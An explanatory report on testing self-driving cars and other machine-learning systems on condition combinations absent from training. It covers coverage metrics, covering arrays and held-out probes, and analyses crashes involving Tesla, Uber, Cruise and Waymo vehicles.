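# Testing autonomous vehicles and aircraft on combinations of conditions they were not trained on

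## What it means to test on an unseen combination

Automated cars and some aircraft systems rely on machine learning. Engineers adjust a program on many recorded or simulated examples until its outputs are right often enough, rather than writing a rule for every situation. To test such a system on an unseen combination, a tester finds conditions that each occur in the examples but never together, stages them together, and measures what the vehicle does.

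Suppose a car's developers trained it on thousands of hours of night driving, all on streets without pedestrians, and on thousands of hours of driving among pedestrians, all by day. The car then encounters a pedestrian walking along an unlit urban road. Although its training included both darkness and pedestrians, it may not brake, because its program may have learned to detect people by cues that darkness removes, such as the colour of clothing or a shadow on the ground.

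A factor is a condition that can vary, and a value is one setting of it. For example, light is a factor with the value "unlit night", road type has the value "urban" and road user has the value "pedestrian". A combination is a set of values of different factors occurring together. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) uses the software testers' term "t-way combination" for one that involves t factors, so an unlit night with a pedestrian is a 2-way combination, and adding the urban road makes it 3-way. A scenario also describes the scene and how it unfolds, including the width of the road, the car's speed and the moment the pedestrian steps off the kerb. One combination can therefore occur in a great many scenarios, and the tester has to pick some of them.

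Light varies continuously. As Cody and Freeman note, testers have to divide a continuous factor into a finite number of bins before they can count anything, and where they draw the boundaries can decide the result. If "night" is a single bin and all the night recordings come from lit streets, an unlit road at night is a new condition, even though it has the same label as the recordings.

Developers state an operational design domain (ODD) for a self-driving car. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines this as the operating conditions the system was specifically designed for, including any limits on geography, weather or time of day. The ODD determines which gaps in the training data matter. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from an automotive standards association, gives the example of a motorway system that drives only on dry,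 divided four-lane roads. A lack of training data on pedestrians in dark city streets is not a defect for that system, but it is a serious one for an urban taxi that works around the clock.

### Why a random test set misses the gap

Developers adjust the program on a training set of examples and measure its performance on a test set that they hold back. They usually pool all the recordings and draw the test set at random, which makes the two sets alike by design.

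In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 clips, 20,000 show night driving, 10,000 show a pedestrian and none show both. A test set made from a random fifth of the pool will hold roughly 4,000 night clips and 2,000 pedestrian clips, and still none with both. The car can score 99% on that test set without being tested on a single pedestrian at night. Even ten such clips in the pool would hardly help. About eight would land in the training set, so the combination would no longer be unseen, and the other two could change the score by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. The chance that all ten would land in the test set is about one in ten million.

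Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that the prominent benchmarks in CARLA, the driving simulator most researchers use, typically test models on the scenarios they trained on, so a high score can reflect memorisation.

In *Autonomous Systems*, NIST, the US national metrology laboratory, argues that long test campaigns may not prevent failures in extremely rare circumstances if miles or hours are the only measure of thoroughness. It recommends measuring coverage instead, which is the share of a defined set of combinations that the tests include. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used images of handwritten digits to show that coverage can help testers choose test sets that are harder for a model. Digits are very different from traffic, but the method needs only labelled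 data.

### New combinations, new values and hostile scenes

An unseen combination is absent from the training data, although each of its values appears there. An unseen value, such as snow for a car trained only on dry roads, never appears there at all. The difference affects what a failure means. A car that fails in snow may have learned nothing about slippery surfaces, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian at night, after training on pedestrians and night driving separately, has failed to combine what it learned about each.

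In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image-recognition models and varied what they withheld from training. They used six data sets that label the value of every property of the pictured object, such as its shape, size or colour. Almost every model reached perfect accuracy on familiar combinations. When a value was missing from training altogether, no model generalised properly on any of the data sets. Performance on unseen combinations of known values was between these two results.

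Camposampiero and colleagues also found that, in most cases, accuracy fell as the withheld combinations got smaller. Withholding a pair means removing every example that contains it, whereas withholding only a triple can leave each of its pairs in the training data. A network that has fused two properties into one internal feature can still succeed when the triple is missing, because its training included that pair in other examples, but it cannot succeed when the pair itself is missing. In the case of the dark urban road, a car trained with pedestrians on unlit country lanes faces an easier test than a car never trained with pedestrians in the dark, though a tester could accurately call both tests "unseen". Because the experiments used mostly simple images and the task was to name properties, the finding that smaller missing combinations tended to be harder is better evidence about driving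 than the accuracy figures are.

Industry terms come close to this distinction but do not quite match it. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value, while BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more. The January 2020 wording of "corner case" came closer by also requiring each value to lie within the system's capabilities. But both definitions depend on rarity, and a combination that is common in the world, such as a pedestrian at night, can still be missing from a particular training set. Usage also varies. ARCADE's *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021), the record of a European workshop on automated driving, notes that a German-American specification and a UN working group define "edge case" differently.

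A hostile scene is different from an unseen combination. A search program or an attacker adjusts the scene until the system fails, for example by shifting the pedestrian's first step by tenths of a second until the car can barely stop. The resulting scene may contain only familiar values in familiar combinations, in broad daylight, so a failure reveals a weak point that may have nothing to do with gaps in the training data. Both kinds of test are useful. A study by Klück and colleagues, listed by NIST, compared them on automated driving systems. Tests that covered 3-way combinations exposed every type of fault on the researchers' list, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment.

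### How fast the combinations multiply

There are usually too many complete combinations of conditions to test them all. Ten factors with four values each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, complete combinations. They have only 720 pairs of values, because ten factors form 45 pairs and each pair of factors can take 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. In general, n factors with at most v values each give no more than n(n − 1)/2 × v² pairs, a bound that appears in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018). The gap between complete combinations and pairs widens quickly as factors are added. *nn-dependability-kit* (2018), which describes a toolkit for checking neural networks in cars, puts a practical list at up to 40 categories. Even with two values each, 40 categories have about 1.1 trillion complete combinations, compared with 3,120 pairs.

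Each scene also covers 45 of the 720 pairs, because it sets a value for all ten factors. The table extends these counts to larger combinations. Its last column is a lower limit on the number of scenes needed, since any t factors can be set in 4 to the power t ways and one scene can show only one of them.

| Factors in the combination | Number of combinations | Contained in one scene | Scenes needed, at the very least |
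|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

How many combinations a tester must cover depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. NIST reports that all, or nearly all, failures involve no more than six factors. If that holds for driving, a few thousand well-chosen scenes could in principle stand in for a million. Whether it holds is very uncertain. Cody and Freeman trace the related finding, that most faults come from two to four interacting parts, to conventional software, and NIST stresses that a neural network's behaviour does not come from written logic as ordinary code's does.

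Combinations that cannot occur have to be removed from the list, so 720 is the maximum number. *ComOpT* (2021), which presents a tool for generating driving tests, gives the example of a left turn on a straight road.

### The parts of a held-out probe

A held-out probe is a test that a tester builds around one unseen combination and that the developers keep out of training and tuning. It needs the combination itself, proof that the training set lacked it, a matched familiar scene, a statement of the required safe behaviour, and a pass criterion. The tester should choose a combination that lies inside the operational design domain (ODD) and on which a failure could hurt someone.

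The strongest proof that a combination is unseen comes from deliberately removing it from the training data. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), the researchers took real driving video from Tokyo and withheld all daytime turns, but kept daytime driving straight ahead and turns at night. Their models generate video and do not steer a car. They counted a steering angle of at least 10 degrees as a turn, and labelled a clip as night if it was recorded during night hours or in a tunnel. A daytime drive through a tunnel therefore counted as night, and proof that a combination is absent is only as reliable as such labels. Absence is harder to establish for large pretrained models. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on their test scenarios but allow pretraining on internet-scale data, because they consider it impractical to trace what such data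 contain. For models pretrained this way, "unseen" can only mean unseen in the driving data.

The matched familiar scene differs from the unfamiliar one only in the change under test; Fail2Drive does this with paired routes. The fall in performance from familiar to unfamiliar conditions is the generalisation gap. *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026), a computer vision study that withheld pairings such as certain roof shapes with certain building uses, reports the gap as one minus the ratio of the unseen score to the seen score. By this measure, a car that avoids 90% of pedestrians by day and 60% in the dark has a gap of one third. A car that falls from 30% to 20% has the same gap, so testers should report the raw scores as well.

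Comparing against one matched scene may not be enough to show that the combination caused a failure. If the car does worse with a pedestrian at night than with a pedestrian by day, it could be driving worse at night whatever is on the road. To tell the difference, the tester also needs the dark road and the daylight road without a pedestrian. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested three of these four conditions. They took 246 recorded scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each, one with the pedestrian erased and one darkened to resemble night. On average, all six driving models they tested changed their planned path more for the darkening than for the missing pedestrian, although an independent detector could still find the person in about 90% of the darkened images. This result is worrying for the scene at the start of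 this section. But the study has no darkened version without the pedestrian, its "night" is a filter over the original picture, and it does not establish that any model's training data lacked pedestrians at night.

Testers have to fix the required behaviour and the pass criterion before the run, and "no collision" is a poor choice for either. Yang and colleagues observe that a model that plans very short movements can score as well as one that detects the pedestrian and yields. One of the six models they tested planned to cover only half the distance the human driver covered. They therefore counted a response as avoidance only if the plan shifted by at least half a metre and the shift gained at least half a metre of clearance. Where they had a darkened version to compare, the pedestrian also had to shift the plan more than the darkening did. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian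 in view would have passed within a metre of the person. With the pedestrian in view, the response counted as avoidance in 15 of those cases (1.9%).

The criterion should also specify how many runs the car must pass. By the usual statistical standard, even thirty passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

### Closed-loop tests and the safety case

Yang and colleagues ran an open-loop test, in which the model proposed a path for a recorded image but could not change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next. If the car brakes late, the pedestrian is closer in the next frame, and if it drifts, its camera views the road from a new angle. Small errors can therefore grow, but a car that ignores a pedestrian at first may also still stop in time. An open-loop score can't show whether either will happen. Closed-loop tests can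 take place in a simulator, on a track or on the road. Simulation is the cheapest and safest option for a scene like this one, though Gerstenecker and colleagues, who use it, do not claim that their results carry over directly to real streets.

A probe that the car passes is one piece of evidence for a safety case, which BSI's *Safety case* (2023) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. For the urban taxi, the developers might argue that the car avoids pedestrians throughout its ODD. They would cite ordinary test results and the probes, explain why the chosen combinations suffice, and state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they have dealt with the hazards they know about.

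If the car fails the probe, the developers can collect night recordings with pedestrians and retrain it. The combination is then no longer unseen, so they need a new probe to find out whether the car has improved more generally or has only learned this one case. They can also narrow the conditions in which they claim the car is safe. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says developers may need to do this if they cannot demonstrate enough safety within the stated conditions. For this car, that would mean keeping off unlit roads after dark.

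## Road failures described as rare combinations

Accounts of real crashes usually work backward from the failure to a combination of conditions that explains it, whereas a held-out probe tests a chosen combination to see whether it causes a failure. The best-known example of such an account concerns the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016. NIST attributes that crash to "a very rare four-factor combination" of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car, and cites it as a reason to measure coverage. The investigators' documents point to the simpler explanation that Tesla had not designed the car's emergency braking for vehicles crossing its path.

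### The white trailer in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, controlling its speed and steering. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes, and the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof. The driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). The car gave no collision warning and did not brake.

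The rare-combination account came from Tesla. In a blog post quoted by Teslarati, a news site, the company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. It also mentioned the trailer's height, its position across the road and "extremely rare" circumstances. NIST cites this post and an NTSB press release. The evidence about the sky is limited. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Tesla may still be right, because a white trailer can blend into a bright sky without glare. The NTSB recovered images from the car's camera, but none related to the crash, so they can't be used to check Tesla's account.

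The evidence about the truck's direction is much better. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the car braked automatically only if its camera and radar agreed on a target. The camera's software classified targets using a large data set of the rear views of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car, so a crossing trailer was a poor match for both sensors. Tesla replied to the regulator that the system detects slow, decelerating and stopped vehicles "moving in the same general direction", and that the company had validated it for front-to-rear collisions.

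Shortly after the crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a comparable Mercedes on a track. Both avoided a collision in most rear-end tests. Neither responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed ahead of it or turned left across its path, so the failure did not depend on a high trailer.

A second fatal crash suggests that the failure in the first did not depend on a bright sky. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, before dawn. Again the car neither warned the driver nor braked. Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the warning and braking systems to activate for crossing traffic. It also said that the vision system had not tracked the truck consistently and that the system's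 detections had never matched the radar's. The second car was a different model, and darkness may have caused other difficulties, so this crash cannot prove that the sky played no part in the first.

One detail in the 2017 NTSB report suggests that Tesla's account could be partly right. The cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. Poor contrast between the trailer and the sky could therefore have removed a last chance to brake, although the radar would still have had to detect the trailer.

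The factors here are the type of vehicle, the side facing the car, its direction of movement, its height, its colour and the brightness of the sky. The system was familiar with vehicles seen from behind. The side view looks more like an unseen value than part of an unseen combination, because a data set of only rear views has no side views of trucks of any colour. This is uncertain, because NHTSA does not say whether the data set had no side views or included some that the developers had not marked as targets.

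The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing him to disengage for long periods. Its statement of probable cause mentions neither the trailer's colour nor the sky. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NHTSA found no defect, since the braking system had worked as designed.

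Tesla's software update of September 2016 mainly addressed driver attention. It shortened the time before a hands-off warning and disabled automatic steering for a while after repeated warnings. NHTSA also mentions improvements to emergency braking, but Tesla's statement about the Delray Beach crash shows that the system was still not designed to handle crossing traffic in 2019. The new warnings did not help in that crash because the driver had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before impact, and at 69 mph the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds.

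### The pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any pedestrian crossing. The road had street lighting, and the NTSB found that the automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her. The evidence therefore does not point to darkness as the cause, even though the case looks like a real version of the pedestrian-at-night example.

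The system detected her but misclassified her, first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that it never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. They wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". They also found that the system could not predict her path because it kept changing her classification.

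WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that 1.2 seconds before impact, the system identified the pedestrian as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then it was too late to brake safely. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the human operator to take over. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

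The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and for an inadequate safety culture.

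The relevant factors are the road user, what she was pushing, where she crossed and the lighting. The system had classes for vehicles and bicyclists and, judging by the investigators' wording, could apparently also handle pedestrians at crosswalks. It failed on the combination of a pedestrian and a place with no crosswalk. The bicycle may have made the classification less stable, but the investigators did not separate its effect from the location's.

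This system failed on a combination of conditions, but the failure may have been unrelated to missing training data. The published findings do not show what recordings Uber used. Even with thousands of clips of people crossing between junctions, a system whose design made no allowance for them could still have failed. Collecting more clips would not remove a bad assumption from the design, but a test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk could have exposed either problem.

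The combination may not have been rare. The central reservation had a brick feature that looked like a path, and four signs told pedestrians not to cross, which suggests that someone expected them to try. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a nearby stretch. A music event probably raised that figure, and the count does not show how many people crossed the road.

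After the crash, Uber changed the safeguards around its automated system. It kept the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Fortune (2019) reports that the company also made extensive changes to the self-driving system itself.

### The bending bus and the towed pickup

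Two later collisions fit the idea of a combination failure better, although the explanations come mainly from the companies involved. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph, without injuring anyone. Cruise said in its recall that the car had first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved in front of the car. According to Cruise, the software then predicted the rear section's movement from the expected path of the hidden front section, although the rear section was in plain view and slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise changed the software within days and recalled 300 cars.

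The factors in this failure are the type of vehicle, which part of it was visible, and whether it was slowing. The mistake depended on the ability of Cruise's software to represent an articulated bus, since a rigid bus has no separate front section to follow. If the front section had stayed in view, the car could have detected that it was slowing too. The failure seems to have required both an articulated bus and a hidden front section. Cruise's account does not show whether its training data lacked that combination. The fault could equally have been in the rule that linked the two sections.

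The order of events mattered too, because the front section had to be visible before it was hidden. A tester could stage "articulated bus, front hidden" with the front hidden from the start, see the car brake normally and miss the fault.

The other collision happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup extended across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck kept facing different directions. The company updated its fleet over the following weeks and in February 2024 filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

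Waymo's cars had almost certainly encountered pickups, tow trucks and vehicles standing at odd angles before, though Waymo did not say in its explanation what its training data contained. The cars probably failed because of the combination of the direction the pickup faced and the direction it moved, since vehicles normally travel the way they point. The second collision shows that the first was not just due to timing. But both cars hit the same pickup, so we cannot tell from the collisions whether the tow, the reversed position or the angle was essential.

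### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, with some exceptions for divided roads. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses about twenty times that school year. The district reported further violations after Waymo updated the software in November. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

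The Atlanta incident may have involved an unusual combination of conditions. The car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from there. The Austin cases look more like a failure to follow a rule. Children board school buses every school day, the law spells out what drivers must do, and the violations recurred in one city.

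A combination of conditions could still explain some of the violations. If the cars stopped correctly for most buses but often passed those on the opposite side of a wide road, for example, the combination of bus and road layout would matter. Investigators couldn't determine this from a list of violations alone. They would also need records of when the cars stopped for a bus, to compare with the times they passed one.

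### Why hindsight makes crashes look rare

Any crash becomes a rare combination if the description includes enough detail. If four independent conditions each hold for a tenth of all driving, all four coincide in one ten-thousandth of it. Adding that the driver wore a blue shirt, as a tenth of drivers do, makes the crash appear ten times rarer but explains it no better. Someone who has recorded twenty conditions at a crash also has 4,845 ways to choose four of them to include in the description.

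The frequency of the important conditions is a better guide. Trucks routinely crossed the road at the Delray Beach site, where security staff estimated that about 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left the farm beside the highway each day.

If four factors caused a crash together, changing any one of them would have let the car cope, and this can be tested. For the Williston crash, a tester could vary the trailer's colour (white or dark), its height (high or low), its direction (crossing or travelling ahead of the car) and the sky (bright or dull), which gives 16 scenes. If the car fails only when all four original conditions are present, NIST's description is right. If it fails in all eight crossing scenes and passes the other eight, direction alone explains the failure. The track tests and the Delray Beach crash cover only some of these scenes, and their conditions do not match exactly,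 but both favour direction as the explanation. A tester could study the Tempe crash the same way, with eight scenes that vary the bicycle, the crosswalk and the light.

Repeating the scenes shows which conditions matter, but not why. An inventory of the training data would show whether the system had been trained on a combination, and design documents would show whether the developers had excluded it. The public accounts of these cases include no such inventory. Records of the driver's or operator's attention explain only why nobody made up for the system's failure. In both Williston and Tempe, the automation failed and the person supervising it was not watching.

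Writing the list of factors before a crash is the best protection against hindsight bias. The table gives a judgement on whether a reasonable list would have covered each scene.

| Case | Values the list would need | Likely to be on a list written beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston | Truck; crossing the car's path | Yes. Colour and sky are less likely, and probably unnecessary |
| Uber, Tempe | Pedestrian; away from a crosswalk | Yes. Pushing a bicycle only if the list covers what people carry or push |
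| Cruise, San Francisco | Articulated bus; front section hidden; slowing | Partly. Bus type and hidden objects are obvious factors, but a hidden section of a visible bus is not |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Vehicle under tow; facing a different way from its movement | Partly. Towing is an obvious value, but the mismatch in direction is easy to miss |
| Waymo, Austin | School bus; lights flashing; stop sign out | Yes. Traffic law already describes it |

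Such a list already existed for the 2016 Williston crash. By 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA had staged crossing-path tests and found that emergency braking systems could not respond reliably, whatever their settings. The project's report treated these tests as outside its scope and said the capability was unlikely to reach the market soon. After the crash, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its braking systems up to the 2016 model year were designed for crossing traffic. The agency did not seek comments on draft research tests for driver-assistance systems that included cross traffic until November 2019 (NHTSA, 2020).

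The gap was therefore known, and Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with controlled access. But the car did not enforce that limit, so drivers could use Autopilot on roads where trucks crossed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions they designed them for. During a later investigation, Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, because the driver decides where to use them.

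## Counting the combinations a training set lacks

Once testers have a list of factors, they can find the gaps in a training set by counting. They label every training scene with one value per factor, list the combinations that occur and look for the ones that don't. Software testers have long counted combinations this way for ordinary programs, and researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST have adapted the method to training data.

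### Covering every pair

The t-way coverage of a data set is the number of t-way combinations that occur in it divided by the number that could occur. For example, a scene might be described by four factors with two values each: road (rural or urban), light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and road user (car or pedestrian). These factors allow 16 complete scenes and 24 pairs of values.

Suppose the training set holds three scenes and a tester adds two probes.

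| Scene | Road | Light | Weather | Road user | Pairs it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Rural | Day | Dry | Car | 6 |
| Training 2 | Urban | Day | Rain | Pedestrian | 6 |
| Training 3 | Rural | Night | Rain | Car | 5 |
| Probe 1 | Rural | Night | Dry | Pedestrian | 4 |
| Probe 2 | Urban | Night | Dry | Car | 3 |

The training scenes contain all eight values but only 17 of the 24 pairs, so their 2-way coverage is 71%. The seven missing pairs are urban–night, urban–dry, urban–car, rural–pedestrian, night–dry, night–pedestrian and dry–pedestrian. Together, the two probes contain all seven.

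The score depends on which definition of coverage a tester uses. Simos, Kleine and colleagues define a stricter version in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*. It counts a pair of factors only if every combination of their values occurs. In the example, each of the six pairs of factors is missing at least one combination, so the same training set scores zero by that definition.

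A covering array is a set of tests that contains every t-way combination at least once. The five scenes in the table form one for pairs, and no set of four scenes could. The reduction from all 16 scenes is modest here, but it grows quickly as factors are added, because the size of a good array rises only with the logarithm of the number of factors. A common algorithm, IPOG, starts with every combination of the first t factors and then adds the other factors one at a time. For each existing test, it picks the value of the new factor that covers the most new combinations, and then it adds tests for any combinations still missing.

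A covering array for pairs can miss many larger combinations. The five scenes contain 20 of the 32 possible triples. All six pairs in the scene urban–night–dry–pedestrian occur somewhere in the table, but no row has a pedestrian on an urban road at night, the case this report began with. A car could pass both probes and still fail there. For example, lit shop windows behind a pedestrian might confuse its camera, a problem that would arise only with a pedestrian in a town at night.

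### Comparing the test set with the training set

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two data sets with each other instead of comparing one with everything possible. They called it set difference combinatorial coverage. For a test set and a training set, it is

(t-way combinations in the test set but not in the training set) ÷ (t-way combinations in the test set).

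Zero means the training set contained every combination in the test set, and one means it contained none of them. The two probes have six pairs each but share night–dry, so together they contain 11 different pairs. Seven of those are missing from the training set, so the measure is 7/11, or about 0.64.

Because the measure is a share, a more thorough test can score lower. Probe 1 alone scores 4/6, or 0.67. Adding Probe 2 covers three more missing pairs but lowers the score.

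The measure also doesn't distinguish unseen combinations from unseen values. Suppose the tester tried a scene with a rural road, daylight and a car, which all appear in the training set, and snow, which does not. Three of the six pairs would be missing from the training set, for a score of 0.5, only because snow is new. The tester can catch this by first calculating the measure for single values. It is zero for the two probes and 1/4 for the snow scene, so the tester can set the snow scene aside before counting pairs.

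### Do the counts predict errors?

Lanus and colleagues tried the measure on models that recognised aircraft in satellite images of California. A model trained on images from the south of the state did worse on images from the north, while one trained on the north did no worse on images from the south. Lanus, Lee and Freeman gave the coverage figures in a 2024 presentation. The northern images covered 93% of the possible combinations and the southern ones 83%. By the set difference measure, the southern set lacked 12% of the combinations in the northern set, and the northern set lacked 2% of those in the southern set.

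The measure predicted the right direction, but for only one pair of regions, and a random guess would be right half the time. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) summarizes the result as showing that a data set with greater coverage leads to a better model, but two regions are too few to establish this.

Cody and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with the handwritten digits mentioned earlier. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits turned by 15 to 90 degrees. They gave each image four factors:

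- the digit itself
- whether the digit has a closed loop
- how bright the image is on average, in four bins
- which of 25 regions it falls into on a map of the images' overall appearance, which a second network produced

Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% on digits rotated 90 degrees. The share of test pairs missing from the training set was 7% at 15 degrees, where the network still got 95% right, and only 9% at 90 degrees. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test set, rose at every step, from 4% to 28%. But whether a network misreads one image cannot depend on which other images are in the test set, so the reverse measure can only be an indirect sign of how much the test images differ from the training images.

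Within each test set, though, the network was less accurate on images with missing pairs. At 15 degrees, it was right on 96% of the images whose pairs were all in the training set and on 81% of the 161 images with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. This result is more useful for choosing probes, because testers have to decide which scenes to stage. But it does not isolate the effect of unseen combinations, because some of the images may have landed in a region of the map that held no upright digits, which would make the region itself an unseen value.

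Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one with digits rotated by 15 degrees only and one with digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On test images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the broader set gave about 85% accuracy overall, against 73% for the narrower one. Coverage is only one possible reason, because the broader set also had more images (12,000 against 9,000) and included one of the three test angles. The set difference measure was nearly the same for both sets (0.070 and 0.078), although the number of test images with a missing pair fell from 1,337 to 232. A tester should therefore report how many scenes contain a gap as well as how many gaps there are.

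The evidence conflicts on whether collecting the missing examples and retraining on them helps. When Cody and colleagues retrained the network only on images with missing pairs, it did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling more widely, from the map regions where the gaps occurred, did help. Yet Lanus, Lee and Freeman cite a 2021 study in which a few images chosen by the measure worked better than the same number chosen at random. If a car's training set lacks pedestrians at night, the cautious approach is to collect images of ordinary night driving and ordinary pedestrians as well as pedestrians at night.

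Cody and Freeman then tested three types of classifier on six public data sets, with subjects ranging from wine to breast cancer. They used the reverse measure because it had tracked errors better. In 17 of the 18 pairings of classifier and data set, the measure clearly differed between the examples the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Part of the difference may come from group size alone. An accurate classifier makes few errors, and any small group of examples leaves out more of the training combinations than a large group does. That would also explain why the difference was larger for the more accurate classifiers.

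All these measures treat a combination as covered if it has occurred just once. That makes sense for ordinary software, which does the same thing each time, but a network learns from repetition. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues began counting how often each combination occurs and studying the effect of very uneven counts. Their pilot results suggest that adding more data may not undo the effect. The group's other 2025 work, listed in Virginia Tech's *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation*, deals with face recognition data and the robustness of language models, not driving.

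### Three ways to test emergency braking

The best direct evidence about driving comes from a comparison that did not consider training data. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two prototype emergency braking systems in a simulator. They took their factors from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. Each scene had up to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, whose speeds and positions varied.

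The researchers generated scenes in three ways from the same list of values. The combinatorial method used covering arrays, first for pairs of values and then for triples. The search method made new scenes from the ones that had come closest to a crash. The random method picked values at random and discarded impossible scenes. They ran the search and random methods ten times each.

| Method | Scenes per suite | Crashes, first system | Crashes, second system | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
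|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 29–52 | 18–49 | 80% | 34% |
| Search | Roughly 900–1,000 | 104–267 | 109–661 | About 75% | About 30% |
| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 77 | 100% | 42% |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 | 100% | 100% |

Search produced by far the most crashes per scene, but many were alike because the method keeps trying scenes similar to those that have already caused crashes. Klück and colleagues sorted the crashes into five types: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting either of two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. With the first system, the suite of all pairs produced no crashes with the vehicle ahead, and the suite of all triples produced two in 21,418 scenes. Search produced such crashes in two of its ten suites, and random testing in one. With the second system, neither search nor random testing produced a frontal crash with the second pedestrian,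 while the suite of pairs produced one and the suite of triples 286.

The suite of triples found all five types for both systems, but it was about 22 times the size of the others. Size cannot fully explain the result, because if head-on crashes with the second pedestrian had been as frequent in random scenes as in the suite of triples, there would have been about 130 of them in the ten random suites, but there were none.

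The five types describe only what the car hit. Two crashes with the same pedestrian can have different causes, so a test that finds all five types can still miss faults. Only the moving objects varied between scenes, so these results cannot show how either system performs in darkness, in rain or on an unusual road layout.

### Do failures involve at most six factors?

Because of its finding that few if any failures involve more than six factors, NIST recommends testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations.

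The data come from conventional software. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo sorted reported faults by the number of conditions that had to coincide to trigger them. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 76% of the faults in a web browser and 70% of those in a web server. Up to three conditions were enough for 95% and 89%, and no fault in either program needed more than six. Klück and colleagues also cite studies of servers and databases in which tests of 4-way to 6-way combinations revealed every fault.

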